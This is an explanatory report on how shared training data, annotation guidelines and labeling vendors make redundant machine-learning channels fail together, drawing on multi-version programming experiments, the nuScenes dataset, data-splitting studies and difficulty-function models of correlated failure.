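# Shared training datasets, annotation guidelines and labeling vendors as sources of dependent failure in machine learning

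## Why redundant channels fail together, and where shared data comes in

Dependent failure occurs when two or more components fail together more often than the product of their separate failure probabilities would predict. It matters most where engineers rely on one component to work when another fails, as in aircraft controls, railway signals and automated cars. Machine learning components can fail this way because they learned the same gap or mistake from the same labeled examples. Two perception systems for a car may come from different developers and use different network designs, yet have learned from the same set of recordings, labeled by one company's staff under one set of written rules (an annotation guideline).

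### Redundancy and the two-channel formula

In engineering, channels are components that do the same task in parallel. In the simplest arrangement, the system works as long as one of two channels does. With three or more, a majority vote can decide. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early software examples. The Airbus A310 airliner ran two separately written programs for its slats and flaps on different microprocessors, and the system disconnected when their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used a similar scheme around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Both designs detect errors only when the programs disagree, so they miss errors that both programs make in the same way.

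Redundancy is attractive mostly because the failure probabilities of independent channels multiply. If three channels fail independently, each on at most one demand in a hundred, all three fail together on at most one demand in a million. Salako and Strigini (2013) use this example in *When Does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures* to explain the appeal, because showing that a program meets the one-in-a-hundred target is affordable, while demonstrating very high reliability directly is expensive and yields limited confidence.

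But multiplying the two channels' failure rates is valid only if their failures are independent. The probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. That second factor equals the second channel's ordinary failure rate only if the first failure carries no information about the second.

The failure correlation ρ (rho) measures how far a pair of channels departs from this. It is the Pearson correlation between the events "channel 1 is wrong" and "channel 2 is wrong" on the same input. If each channel is wrong with probability p, the covariance of the two events is P(both fail) − p², each event has variance p(1−p), and ρ is the first quantity divided by the second. Rearranging gives

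P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p)

For two channels that are each wrong on one input in a thousand (p = 0.001), the formula gives:

| ρ | Joint failures per million inputs | Chance that channel 2 is wrong when channel 1 is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | about 11 | about 1.1% |
| 0.1 | about 101 | about 10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

Here a correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in most statistical work, makes joint failure eleven times as frequent as it would be if the channels were independent. The relative increase is larger for more reliable channels, because the independent term shrinks with the square of p, while the correlation term shrinks roughly in proportion to p. At p = 0.1, the same ρ adds only 9% to the joint failures.

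Small correlations are also hard to rule out. Distinguishing a joint failure rate of one per million from a rate of eleven per million takes roughly a million test inputs with trustworthy answers, and more as the channels improve. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must fail extremely rarely.

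Failures can depend on each other in two ways. In a cascading failure, one channel's failure causes the other's. For example, a camera channel misplaces a pedestrian, and a lidar channel that searches only where the camera directs it finds nobody. In a common-cause failure, a single event or defect makes both channels fail without either one affecting the other. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Separating the channels more strictly, with their own processors and no data passing between them, guards against cascades but not against a common cause that existed before the channels were built, such as a defect in shared training data.

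### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs developed separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same requirements document. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and used a reference program's output as the correct answers.

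Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. The observed count was roughly ten times that, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

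Nor did the overlap stay within one campus. One Virginia program failed 323 times in the million tests and one Irvine program failed 936 times. Independence would predict a joint failure on about 0.3 inputs. The actual number was 323: the Virginia program never failed without the Irvine program failing too. (With unequal failure rates, the formula's p(1−p) becomes the product of the two standard deviations, and ρ for this pair comes to about 0.59.)

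Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles when the requirements called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the substitution fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the requirements document, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. They mainly suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Later models of input difficulty made this idea exact.

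Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the multi-version method at UCLA, and several former students criticized the result, arguing that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a NASA-led group had since tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favored, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. They also reported figures that retellings tend to omit. A single program failed at an average rate of 0.0007, and a majority vote of three failed at 0.00004, about a seventeenfold reduction. Had the programs failed independently at their individual rates, voting would have cut the rate to roughly 0.000001. Redundancy was therefore well worth having in this experiment, but multiplying the probabilities would have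 overstated its value by a factor of about forty.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original requirements document to five coding agents running 23 language models between them, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen. When these were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed, and two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages also failed together. Among the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

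Much of this overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large when the triangle has an obtuse angle. Ron and colleagues name overlapping training corpora and related model lineages as confounders, and the experiment cannot separate the influence of these factors from the difficulty of the problem.

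Voting again reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the mean number of failures was 130.99, compared with 387.44 for a single program, and 11,844 groups never failed. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Each of the three languages, taken alone, also had 419 joint failures, which suggests a single block of inputs on which programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one.

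A broader study of generated code suggests that using different models reduces shared failures more than rewording the prompt does. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. On ordinary test inputs, 65.9% of solution pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on edge cases 71.8% did. A majority vote among five solutions raised the share of problems solved without error from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five solutions came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that gain. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

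### A labeled dataset as a specification

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that the specification for each learning component "is a set of training examples", so a learned component has no requirements document in the traditional sense. Labeling companies also use the word "specification" for the instructions that govern labeling. Kognic's *Annotation Instructions* defines an annotation instruction as a specification of what the customer wants labeled, such as a rule that the box around a car should exclude the side mirrors.

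The parallel suggests that separately built channels can fail together in two ways. The same inputs may be hard for all of them, as they were for the students, because examples of those inputs are few or ambiguous. Or the specification may be wrong. Knight and Leveson had largely excluded this by debugging their specification beforehand. Their students could also email questions about it, and when a question exposed a general flaw, every programmer got the correction. A training algorithm has no such step and fits the labels it receives, so it can learn a consistent labeling mistake as easily as a correct pattern.

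The nuScenes dataset shows where such mistakes and gaps can enter. The company nuTonomy (later Motional) released it in full in 2019, and it became a standard benchmark for automated driving. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) described its design, and *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) added production details that had not appeared in academic papers.

To collect nuScenes, drivers took two Renault Zoe cars with identical sensor layouts through Boston and Singapore. The team picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand from 83 longer drives, favoring busy intersections, construction sites and rare objects. Rain appears in 19.4% of the labeled frames and night in 11.6%, and the most common object class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest. Any two channels that learn from nuScenes share these places and proportions, and the dataset's gaps.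 A gap matters when it falls inside the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work. The channels also share the team's processing of the raw data, which cropped the top 300 pixels off every image and irreversibly corrected the lidar scans for the car's own motion.

The annotation guidelines named 23 object classes and allowed a box only for objects with at least one lidar or radar point. This is sensible, because an object without such a point is probably hidden or far away. But the rule can undermine a car whose camera and lidar channels are meant to cover each other's blind spots. Caesar and colleagues give the sensors' different failure modes as a reason for combining them. If lidar and radar both miss a pedestrian whom the camera can see, the dataset has no box there, and training pushes the camera channel toward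 reporting nothing, so it can learn a blind spot from sensors it does not use. The rule implies that this can happen, but not how often. Annotators' guesses can spread in the same way. When no sensor could observe a distant vehicle's length, they filled it in from typical sizes for the vehicle type.

nuTonomy outsourced the labeling of nuScenes to Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Its annotators labeled two frames from each second of recording and used interpolation to fill in boxes along an object's path. An object keeps one class and one size for as long as it stays in the scene, so a single wrong decision can repeat across as many as 40 frames. Channels trained on these labels share the vendor, its software and its annotators' habits. Channels trained on different types of label may still share them. Panoptic nuScenes, a later extension, assigns a class to every lidar point. To save effort,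 its point labels started from the existing boxes and were then refined by hand. A channel trained on boxes and one trained on points could therefore both have inherited a mistake in a box.

Scale AI ran several rounds of quality checks but did not document them, which Fong and colleagues describe as normal for outside suppliers. nuTonomy's own staff then went through every object in the viewer used for labeling. They also rendered videos of each scene, which exposed several missing labels, and examined objects of unusual size or position. Reviews like this catch departures from the guideline well. But a label that faithfully follows a bad rule will pass, and every downstream channel then receives it as an approved label.

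Developers divide a dataset into a training part, a validation part for tuning and a test part for the final score. The driving dataset nuScenes separates these parts by time, which is adequate for moving objects, but its cars kept returning to the same streets. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples lie within five meters of a training sample. Systems that map the road from sensor data can therefore score well by memorizing streets. Some lost more than 45 points of mean average precision (a score from 0 to 100) when they were trained and tested on separate streets. This overlap can hide joint failures in a redundant pair, because the test doesn't show how either channel performs on the unfamiliar streets they will both face later.

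Developers often train first on another dataset. For camera systems on nuScenes, a popular choice is nuImages, which the same company collected with a similar sensor set-up under similar conditions. If two teams both start with nuImages, the extra images don't make their systems much more independent of each other. Developers then test their systems against labels that engineers call the ground truth. In nuScenes, those labels come from the same vendor and guideline as the training labels, so a channel that has learned a labeling mistake can be scored as correct for repeating it. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the verification data and write its own requirements for it.

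### Random and systematic faults

Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with failures of control systems, distinguishes random faults from systematic ones. A random hardware fault comes from physical wear, as when a chip or sensor gives out at an unpredictable time. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design or production that causes a failure every time the triggering conditions arise, until someone corrects it. If a program has such a flaw, a second copy has it too. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept that wear-out failures can be independent, so duplicating hardware can bring large gains, but that the same conclusion does not carry over to design faults in software.

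A defect in training data is systematic in this sense. If a dataset contains no overturned trucks, or its boxes around cyclists are consistently too small, replacing the computer does not fix the defect. Retraining from a new random starting point changes the network's weights, and perhaps the exact inputs on which it fails, but the network still learns from the same deficient examples. One can still assign such a fault a probability p, because the inputs that trigger it appear unpredictably on the road. In the two-channel formula, p then describes how often overturned trucks appear, and both channels encounter the same truck at the same time.

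People who study labels call an error random if it has no consistent direction, such as a box drawn a little too far left on one frame and a little too far right on another. In the functional-safety sense, even these errors are systematic faults, because they are fixed once the dataset is published and every channel that trains on it receives the same ones. They tend to do less harm because they partly cancel over thousands of examples, whereas errors that always point the same way do not cancel however many examples the developers add.

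## Two networks trained on separate halves of a dataset

The simplest way to avoid sharing training data between channels is to divide one dataset into data partitions, parts that have no records in common, and train one network on each. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) credits this method to Hansen and Salamon, who proposed it in 1990. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tried it on small image classifiers, with automated driving in mind. The split lowered the correlation between the networks' failures but not the share of images that both networks got wrong.

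### The testing burden with and without independence

The paper starts from the amount of data needed to test perception in automated cars. In 2019, drivers in Germany covered at least 250 million kilometers per fatal accident. If automated cars should be ten times safer, and perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk, perception may cause one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometers. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer needs to test about three times that distance without such an accident, because a system that just missed the target would pass a shorter test by luck more than 5% of the time. At one labeled frame for every ten meters, 15 billion kilometers come to 1.5 trillion frames. Gottschalk and colleagues get this figure from the most favorable assumptions they consider, and 23,000 trillion frames from the least favorable.

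Now suppose that the car has two channels and perception fails only if both do. If the channels are independent, each may fail once in about 71,000 kilometers, the square root of 5 billion. Testing both to that level takes 52 million frames. If ρ is instead 0.01, the pair fails about a hundredth as often as one channel, by the two-channel formula. Each channel must then go 50 million kilometers between failures, and testing both takes 36.9 billion frames.

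| Arrangement | Labeled frames needed | Labeling cost at €0.775 a frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole system, no credit for redundancy | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 36.9 billion | about €29 billion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | about €40 million |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million | about €1.2 million |

The price per frame is the paper's lowest estimate, based on about five minutes of work at the German minimum wage. Germany's economic output in 2019 was €3.5 trillion.

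(The 52 million depends on a choice of unit. Gottschalk and colleagues take the square root of a failure probability per kilometer. If one assumes independence frame by frame instead, the same arithmetic gives about 5 million. The figure for ρ = 0.01 stays the same either way, since it involves no square root.)

A developer who wants to justify the smaller test by showing that ρ is tiny needs about as much data as the direct test. The full saving requires ρ to be about as small as p, the failure probability of one channel, which is roughly 0.000014 per kilometer here. An estimate of a correlation from N observations has a standard error of about 1/√N, so getting the error below p takes a few times 1/p² observations. Here p² is the failure rate allowed for the whole system, and the developer needs a few times 5 billion kilometers of labeled data.

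Any claim that the channels are nearly independent therefore has to rest largely on how the developers built them. The developers might cite separate training data, among other things.

### Splitting the training data

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small convolutional networks on two standard image datasets, EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters in 26 classes, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs of animals and machines in ten classes. The two networks in a pair shared all or none of their training images, had the same architecture or differed by one layer, and used the same or different rules for setting their initial weights. The team trained each of the eight combinations ten times.

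Only removing the overlap in training images clearly changed ρ, which fell from 0.71 to 0.58 on EMNIST and from about 0.73 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture or the initialization moved ρ by at most 0.01. Statistical tests rejected independence for every combination. Sharing no training images also lowered accuracy, by about 1.5 percentage points on EMNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | ρ | Average accuracy | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
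| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMNIST, shared | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| EMNIST, separate | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, shared | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22.3% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10, separate | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

The last two columns are this report's calculations, made by putting the paper's ρ and accuracy into the two-channel formula. On EMNIST, the effects of lower correlation and lower accuracy cancel out. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy outweighs the lower correlation, and the networks with separate data fail together more often than the networks that shared everything. A developer who tracked only ρ would have seen an improvement on both datasets.

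Gottschalk and colleagues report the one figure that can be used to check this calculation, a joint accuracy of about 93.5% for two ordinarily trained EMNIST networks, which leaves the calculated 6.5%. However, they define joint accuracy both as the chance that at least one network is right and as the accuracy of the two networks' pooled answer. The first definition fits better, because a later table in the paper lists an accuracy of only 92% for the pooled answer of two networks.

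The drop in accuracy is hard to explain. According to the paper, every network trained on half of the available images, so that pairs with shared data would have no advantage. If so, a network's accuracy should not depend on whether its partner trained on the same half or the other one. The drop looks like the effect of less training data, so perhaps the networks with shared data trained on more images. In that case the experiment mixes the effects of sharing and dataset size. It would still describe the choice a real project faces, since a team with one dataset can either give all of it to both channels or half to each.

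The finding about architecture is also narrower than it sounds, because an extra layer is a small change. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared more distant kinds of model on CIFAR-10, all with the same training data. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of decision-tree methods and simpler networks. (They used a different correlation measure and only 2,000 training images, and they did not try to make the models accurate, so the numbers don't transfer.)

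Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation during training by adding a penalty that grew whenever one network's output shifted toward the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty brought ρ on EMNIST down to about 0.5 and raised joint accuracy by almost one percentage point. A heavy penalty pushed ρ below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. With five networks and a strong penalty, one of the five was right only 39% of the time. Lower correlation is not useful if it comes from some networks failing at random.

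### Different views and other partitions

A further experiment used 3D-MNIST, which contains handwritten digits as three-dimensional point clouds. Gottschalk and colleagues gave each of five networks a flat projection from a different angle, as a simplified version of having several sensors. The average ρ was 0.24, much lower than any they had achieved by splitting the data without severely reducing accuracy. For 97% of the digits, at least one of the five networks was right.

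All five networks were still wrong on 3% of the inputs. They averaged about 75% accuracy, so if their failures had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 0.1%. It is hard to tell how much of the low ρ came from the different angles, because the paper compares these networks with the EMNIST networks, which did a different task, and not with 3D-MNIST networks that shared an angle. The paper estimates that the lowest observed correlation would reduce the testing burden by a factor of ten at most.

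Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, split the MNIST training set of handwritten digits into two sets of 30,000 images. They trained one network on each half and added the outputs, repeating this for three versions of the network that differed in numerical precision. The pairs were right on 99.57%, 99.50% and 99.57% of the test digits, while single networks trained on all 60,000 images reached 99.58%, 99.51% and 99.61%. Doran and Reif thought this a promising direction, since combining the two networks nearly makes up for the accuracy each loses by training on half the data. But the pairs were no more accurate than a single network trained on all the data. Pairs in which both networks were trained on all the images and differed only in precision did slightly better, at 99.63% to 99.66%. All these differences amount to a handful of the 10,000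 test images.

Doran and Reif do not report how often the two half-trained networks failed together, but one can calculate this for the fully trained networks from their voting results. Two of these, with error rates of only 0.42% and 0.49%, were both wrong on 24 of the 10,000 digits, which is roughly half of each network's errors. If the errors were independent, the expected number would be 0.2, and ρ is about 0.5.

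In fairness research, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models that share training data tend to fail the same people. The experiment used records of German loan applicants and of respondents to the US census. In one condition all models trained on the same n records, and in the other each model trained on n records of its own. Every model had the same amount of data, and error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, which removes the difficulty with Gottschalk and colleagues' comparison. Models that shared records generally failed the same person more often, though there were exceptions.

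This experiment provides limited evidence about redundant channels. Its models did different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance, so none could have covered for another. The condition with separate records also used two or three times as much data in total, which a team with a fixed dataset cannot do. Still, no later experiment seems to have replaced it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a paper on the risks of everyone using similar models, relies on it as the main empirical support for the idea that shared components cause shared failures.

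Bommasani and colleagues also found that the gap between the conditions closed as the datasets grew. This makes sense because two large random samples from one source contain nearly the same information. Splitting a very large driving dataset would then reduce accuracy only slightly, but it would not make the two networks much more independent.

### Why separate halves still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee published an exact form of Knight and Leveson's explanation, that some inputs are harder than others, in 1985. Salako and Strigini restate it with a difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a channel drawn at random from a given development process fails on input x.

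Take one input x and draw two channels independently. Both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Now average over all the inputs that the system will meet:

P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Two channels built by completely isolated teams, each with its own random half of the data, can therefore still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

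Suppose 99% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.3. A channel then fails on average on 0.399% of inputs. Squaring this, as if the channels failed independently, gives about 16 joint failures per million inputs. The actual number is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3², or about 901 per million, which is 57 times as many, and nearly all of them occur on the hard inputs. The correlation ρ is 0.22, well below what Gottschalk and colleagues measured.

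*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) fits a two-level model of this kind to real failures, with one parameter for the share of hard cases and another for how much harder they are. In such a scheme, the same cases are hard for every model. The paper includes a warning, which also applies to the example, that the failures alone do not show whether the reason lies in the cases or in the way people built the models.

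If two channels train on the same dataset and it happens to contain few examples of some input, both become more likely to fail on that input than channels from this process usually are. Salako and Strigini call a shared factor like this dataset a common influence. In their extended model, it adds a third term to the joint failure probability, which measures how much a channel's chance of failing on an input varies from one possible dataset to the next. Giving each channel its own independent dataset removes this term but leaves the variance of difficulty.

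Salako and Strigini prove that this kind of separation never raises the expected joint failure rate for two channels that come from the same process. The proof requires each channel's own development to stay exactly as it was, with only the link between the two removed. Cutting a dataset in half breaks this condition, because each network now learns from fewer examples and θ goes up. Splitting can then make matters worse, as it seems to have done in the CIFAR-10 result.

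A regularity in image classifiers suggests a lower bound on the dependence that remains when two networks are trained on separate data. According to *Distributional Generalization* (2020), two classifiers trained in the same way on separate datasets agree with each other about as often as each one is right. If each is wrong with probability p, they therefore disagree with probability of about p. They disagree whenever exactly one of them fails, so this happens on at most about p of the inputs. The two networks average 2p failures per input, so both must fail on at least about p/2 of the inputs. For accurate networks this means a ρ of roughly 0.5 or more. The EMNIST and CIFAR-10 figures for separate data are both above this bound.

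Experiments have found that disagreement matches the error rate for certain classifiers and datasets, but at error rates far above what a car can tolerate. If the match held at much lower rates, two channels that were each wrong once in a million inputs would both be wrong at least once in two million, compared with once in a trillion if their errors were independent. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that disagreement equals the error rate on average under one condition. Roughly, if 70% of the networks that a training procedure could produce would call an image a cat, then 70% of such images must be cats, so that the networks' disagreement reflects how ambiguous the images are.

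In a test that bears on the difficulty explanation, Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If uncertainty tracked difficulty perfectly, failures within a group would be nearly independent. In the most uncertain group, with data, architecture and initialization all separate, ρ fell to 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR-10. In the most confident groups, it was close to 1.

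That last number is partly an artifact of the sorting, since two highly confident networks seldom disagree. But when both were highly confident and one was wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too. Mislabeled test images could produce the same pattern, because both networks would classify the letter correctly but be scored as wrong. Whatever the cause, a monitor that flags disagreement or low confidence would miss these cases.

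### Sources that are hard in different places

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both channels come from the same process. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption and gave each channel its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(x) θ_B(x)] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one process are easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independent channels would.

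Return to the example and suppose that the second channel learned from another source, for which a different 1% of inputs is hard. Each channel still fails on 0.399% of inputs. But joint failures now number 0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.001, or about 7 per million, which is 0.44 times the independent value. In between, everything depends on the overlap:

| Share of channel A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million | Relative to independence |
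| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 901 | 57 times |
| Half | 454 | 29 times |
| One in ten | 96 | 6 times |
| One in a hundred | 16 | equal |
| None | 7 | 0.44 times |

The two networks fail independently only when the overlap between their hard inputs is what chance would produce. If one in ten hard inputs is hard for both, the joint failure rate is still six times what independence would predict.

Both models come from conventional software, and several things must hold before they carry over to training data:

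- Each channel must amount to a separate random draw from its process, so that one channel's dataset says nothing about the other's. Anything fixed that the processes have in common, such as an annotation guideline, then belongs in θ. If the guideline gets a certain kind of object wrong, θ is close to 1 there for every channel, however many independent datasets the annotators label under it.
- Both channels must face the same stream of inputs, and the average must run over the inputs of the real operational design domain.
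- Someone must know the right answer for each input, or there is no θ to speak of.
- The results are averages over all the pairs that the processes might produce. The pair that actually goes into a car may be much better or much worse.

Different sources alone are not enough to produce a gain like the one in the bottom row. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, list the conditions under which Littlewood and Miller's model predicts fewer common failures. The design choices behind the two channels must be logically unrelated, the channels' failures must have different causes, and neither method may be better than the other. They add that nobody makes these choices explicitly in deep learning. The choices result from the architecture, the data and the optimization, which makes the conditions hard to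 check.

Some inputs will also be hard whichever half of the data a network is trained on. A network trained on recordings from a snowy city and one trained on recordings from a desert would be weak in different weather. But a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a parked van at night is hard to see in either place, so both difficulty functions are high for that input.

### Separate halves and independently collected data

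Two networks trained on random halves of one dataset have the same difficulty function by construction, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies and the covariance of their failures cannot be negative. With driving recordings, both halves may even contain the same locations if the cars drove the same streets repeatedly. The difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B can differ only if the two networks' training data come from different sources.

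Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, provide the best available comparison. They paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with dozens of others and recorded how often exactly one of the two was right on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of the images. One can calculate ρ and the joint failure rate from their figures:

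| Second network | Training data | Accuracy | ρ | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, trained again | ImageNet | 76.2% | 0.76 | 19.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (very different architecture) | ImageNet | 74.6% | 0.60 | 17.1% |
| SimCLR (different training method) | ImageNet | 75.6% | 0.65 | 17.6% |
| CLIP-L | Images with captions | 76.6% | 0.40 | 12.8% |
| ALIGN | Images with captions | 75.5% | 0.37 | 12.5% |
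| BiT | JFT, another labeled collection | 65.6% | 0.35 | 15.2% |

ρ drops most when the source changes, and for CLIP-L and ALIGN accuracy barely falls. The joint failure rate falls by a third. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that a smaller version of CLIP did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 did better on nature. They suspect this is because people collected the two datasets differently. Littlewood and Miller's model requires this pattern of different strengths.

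The training method changed along with the source. CLIP and ALIGN learned to match images with captions, while the ResNet-50 learned from class labels. Two rows of the table help to separate these causes. SimCLR learns mainly by comparing images rather than from labels, but it trained on ImageNet itself, and its ρ is 0.65. BiT learned from labels, as the ResNet-50 did, but from other images, and its ρ is 0.35. So the source probably matters more than the method, though BiT is also less accurate and has a different architecture. Errors still overlap when the sources are separate. ALIGN and the ResNet-50 are both wrong on 12.5% of the images, about twice the 5.8% expected if their errors were independent.

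Models from different developers can still share sources. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often 38 language models gave the same wrong answers, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance. They ranked all 703 pairs by how different the two models' texts were, as measured with a compression program. The score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The method uses only the models' outputs and cannot determine how much of the overlap comes from training data.

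Developers who start with a network from an independent source often adapt it to local data, which brings back some of the dependence. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues fitted a new final layer to CLIP-L, its ρ with the ResNet-50 rose from 0.40 to 0.50. CLIP-L's accuracy also rose, from 76.6% to 85.0%, and the share of images that both networks got wrong fell from 12.8% to 11.0%.

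## Driving datasets that leave out the same things

Two channels trained on datasets with no recordings in common can still share a blind spot if both datasets lack the same thing. Car size is a well-measured example. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained car detectors on recordings from one place and tested them on recordings from another.

### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

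The team trained two detectors on each of five datasets: KITTI, from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany; nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore; and Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo Open, all from the United States. Both detectors use only lidar and draw a 3D box around every car they find. The figures here are for one of them, PointRCNN.

A detection counts as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true one closely enough. The measure is intersection over union, which is the space that both boxes cover divided by the space that at least one of them covers, and it has to exceed 0.7. Wang and colleagues scored the boxes in full 3D and also as seen from above, where height doesn't matter. On Waymo Open, for unobstructed cars within 30 meters, the scores (out of 100) were:

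| Training data | Place | Seen from above | 3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo Open | US | 90.1 | 85.3 |
| Lyft | US | 87.0 | 64.7 |
| Argoverse | US | 83.8 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | US and Singapore | 78.8 | 36.7 |
| KITTI | Germany | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| KITTI, with car sizes corrected | Germany | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| KITTI, plus ten Waymo Open scenes | Germany and US | 87.4 | 70.9 |

Transfer in the other direction was just as poor. A detector trained on Waymo Open scored 13.1 in 3D on KITTI, compared with 82.5 for one trained on KITTI.

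The detectors trained on the other four datasets found most of the cars in KITTI but drew boxes of the wrong size. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap below 0.4, these detectors did about as well on KITTI as the one trained there. The best-selling vehicle in the US was a pickup truck about 5 meters long, while in Germany it was a compact car about 4 meters long. A lidar captures a car from one side only, so the detector estimates the position of the far side based on the cars in its training data.

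The 0.7 threshold makes the detector's errors look larger than they are. Suppose a predicted box is perfectly centered but too small by the same proportion in every dimension. In 3D it fails once it is about 11% too small, because 0.89³ is about 0.7. Seen from above, it fails only at about 16%. So a score of 11.9 does not mean that the detector missed most cars. Still, 11% of a pickup's length is about half a meter, which matters to a car passing close by.

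To check that size was the main cause, Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true size and left its position and angle alone. The KITTI detector's 3D score on Waymo Open rose from 11.9 to 77.1. True sizes are unknown on the road, but average sizes are easy to get from sales or registration records. The team therefore resized every car in the KITTI training scenes, both the box and the lidar points inside it, by the difference in average length, width and height between the two datasets. Training the detector further on the altered scenes recovered 41 of the 73 points lost in 3D. The same method recovered about half of the loss when a detector trained on Waymo Open was tested on KITTI.

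A cruder version, which added the size difference to the predicted boxes, did much worse. The Waymo Open detector's 3D score on KITTI fell to 3.9, apparently because the detector had already partly adjusted to the smaller cars and the correction overshot.

These datasets differ in more than country. Argoverse and Waymo Open are both American, but moving a model from one to the other still lowers its 3D score by 45 points. They use different lidars and mount their sensors in different positions on the car.

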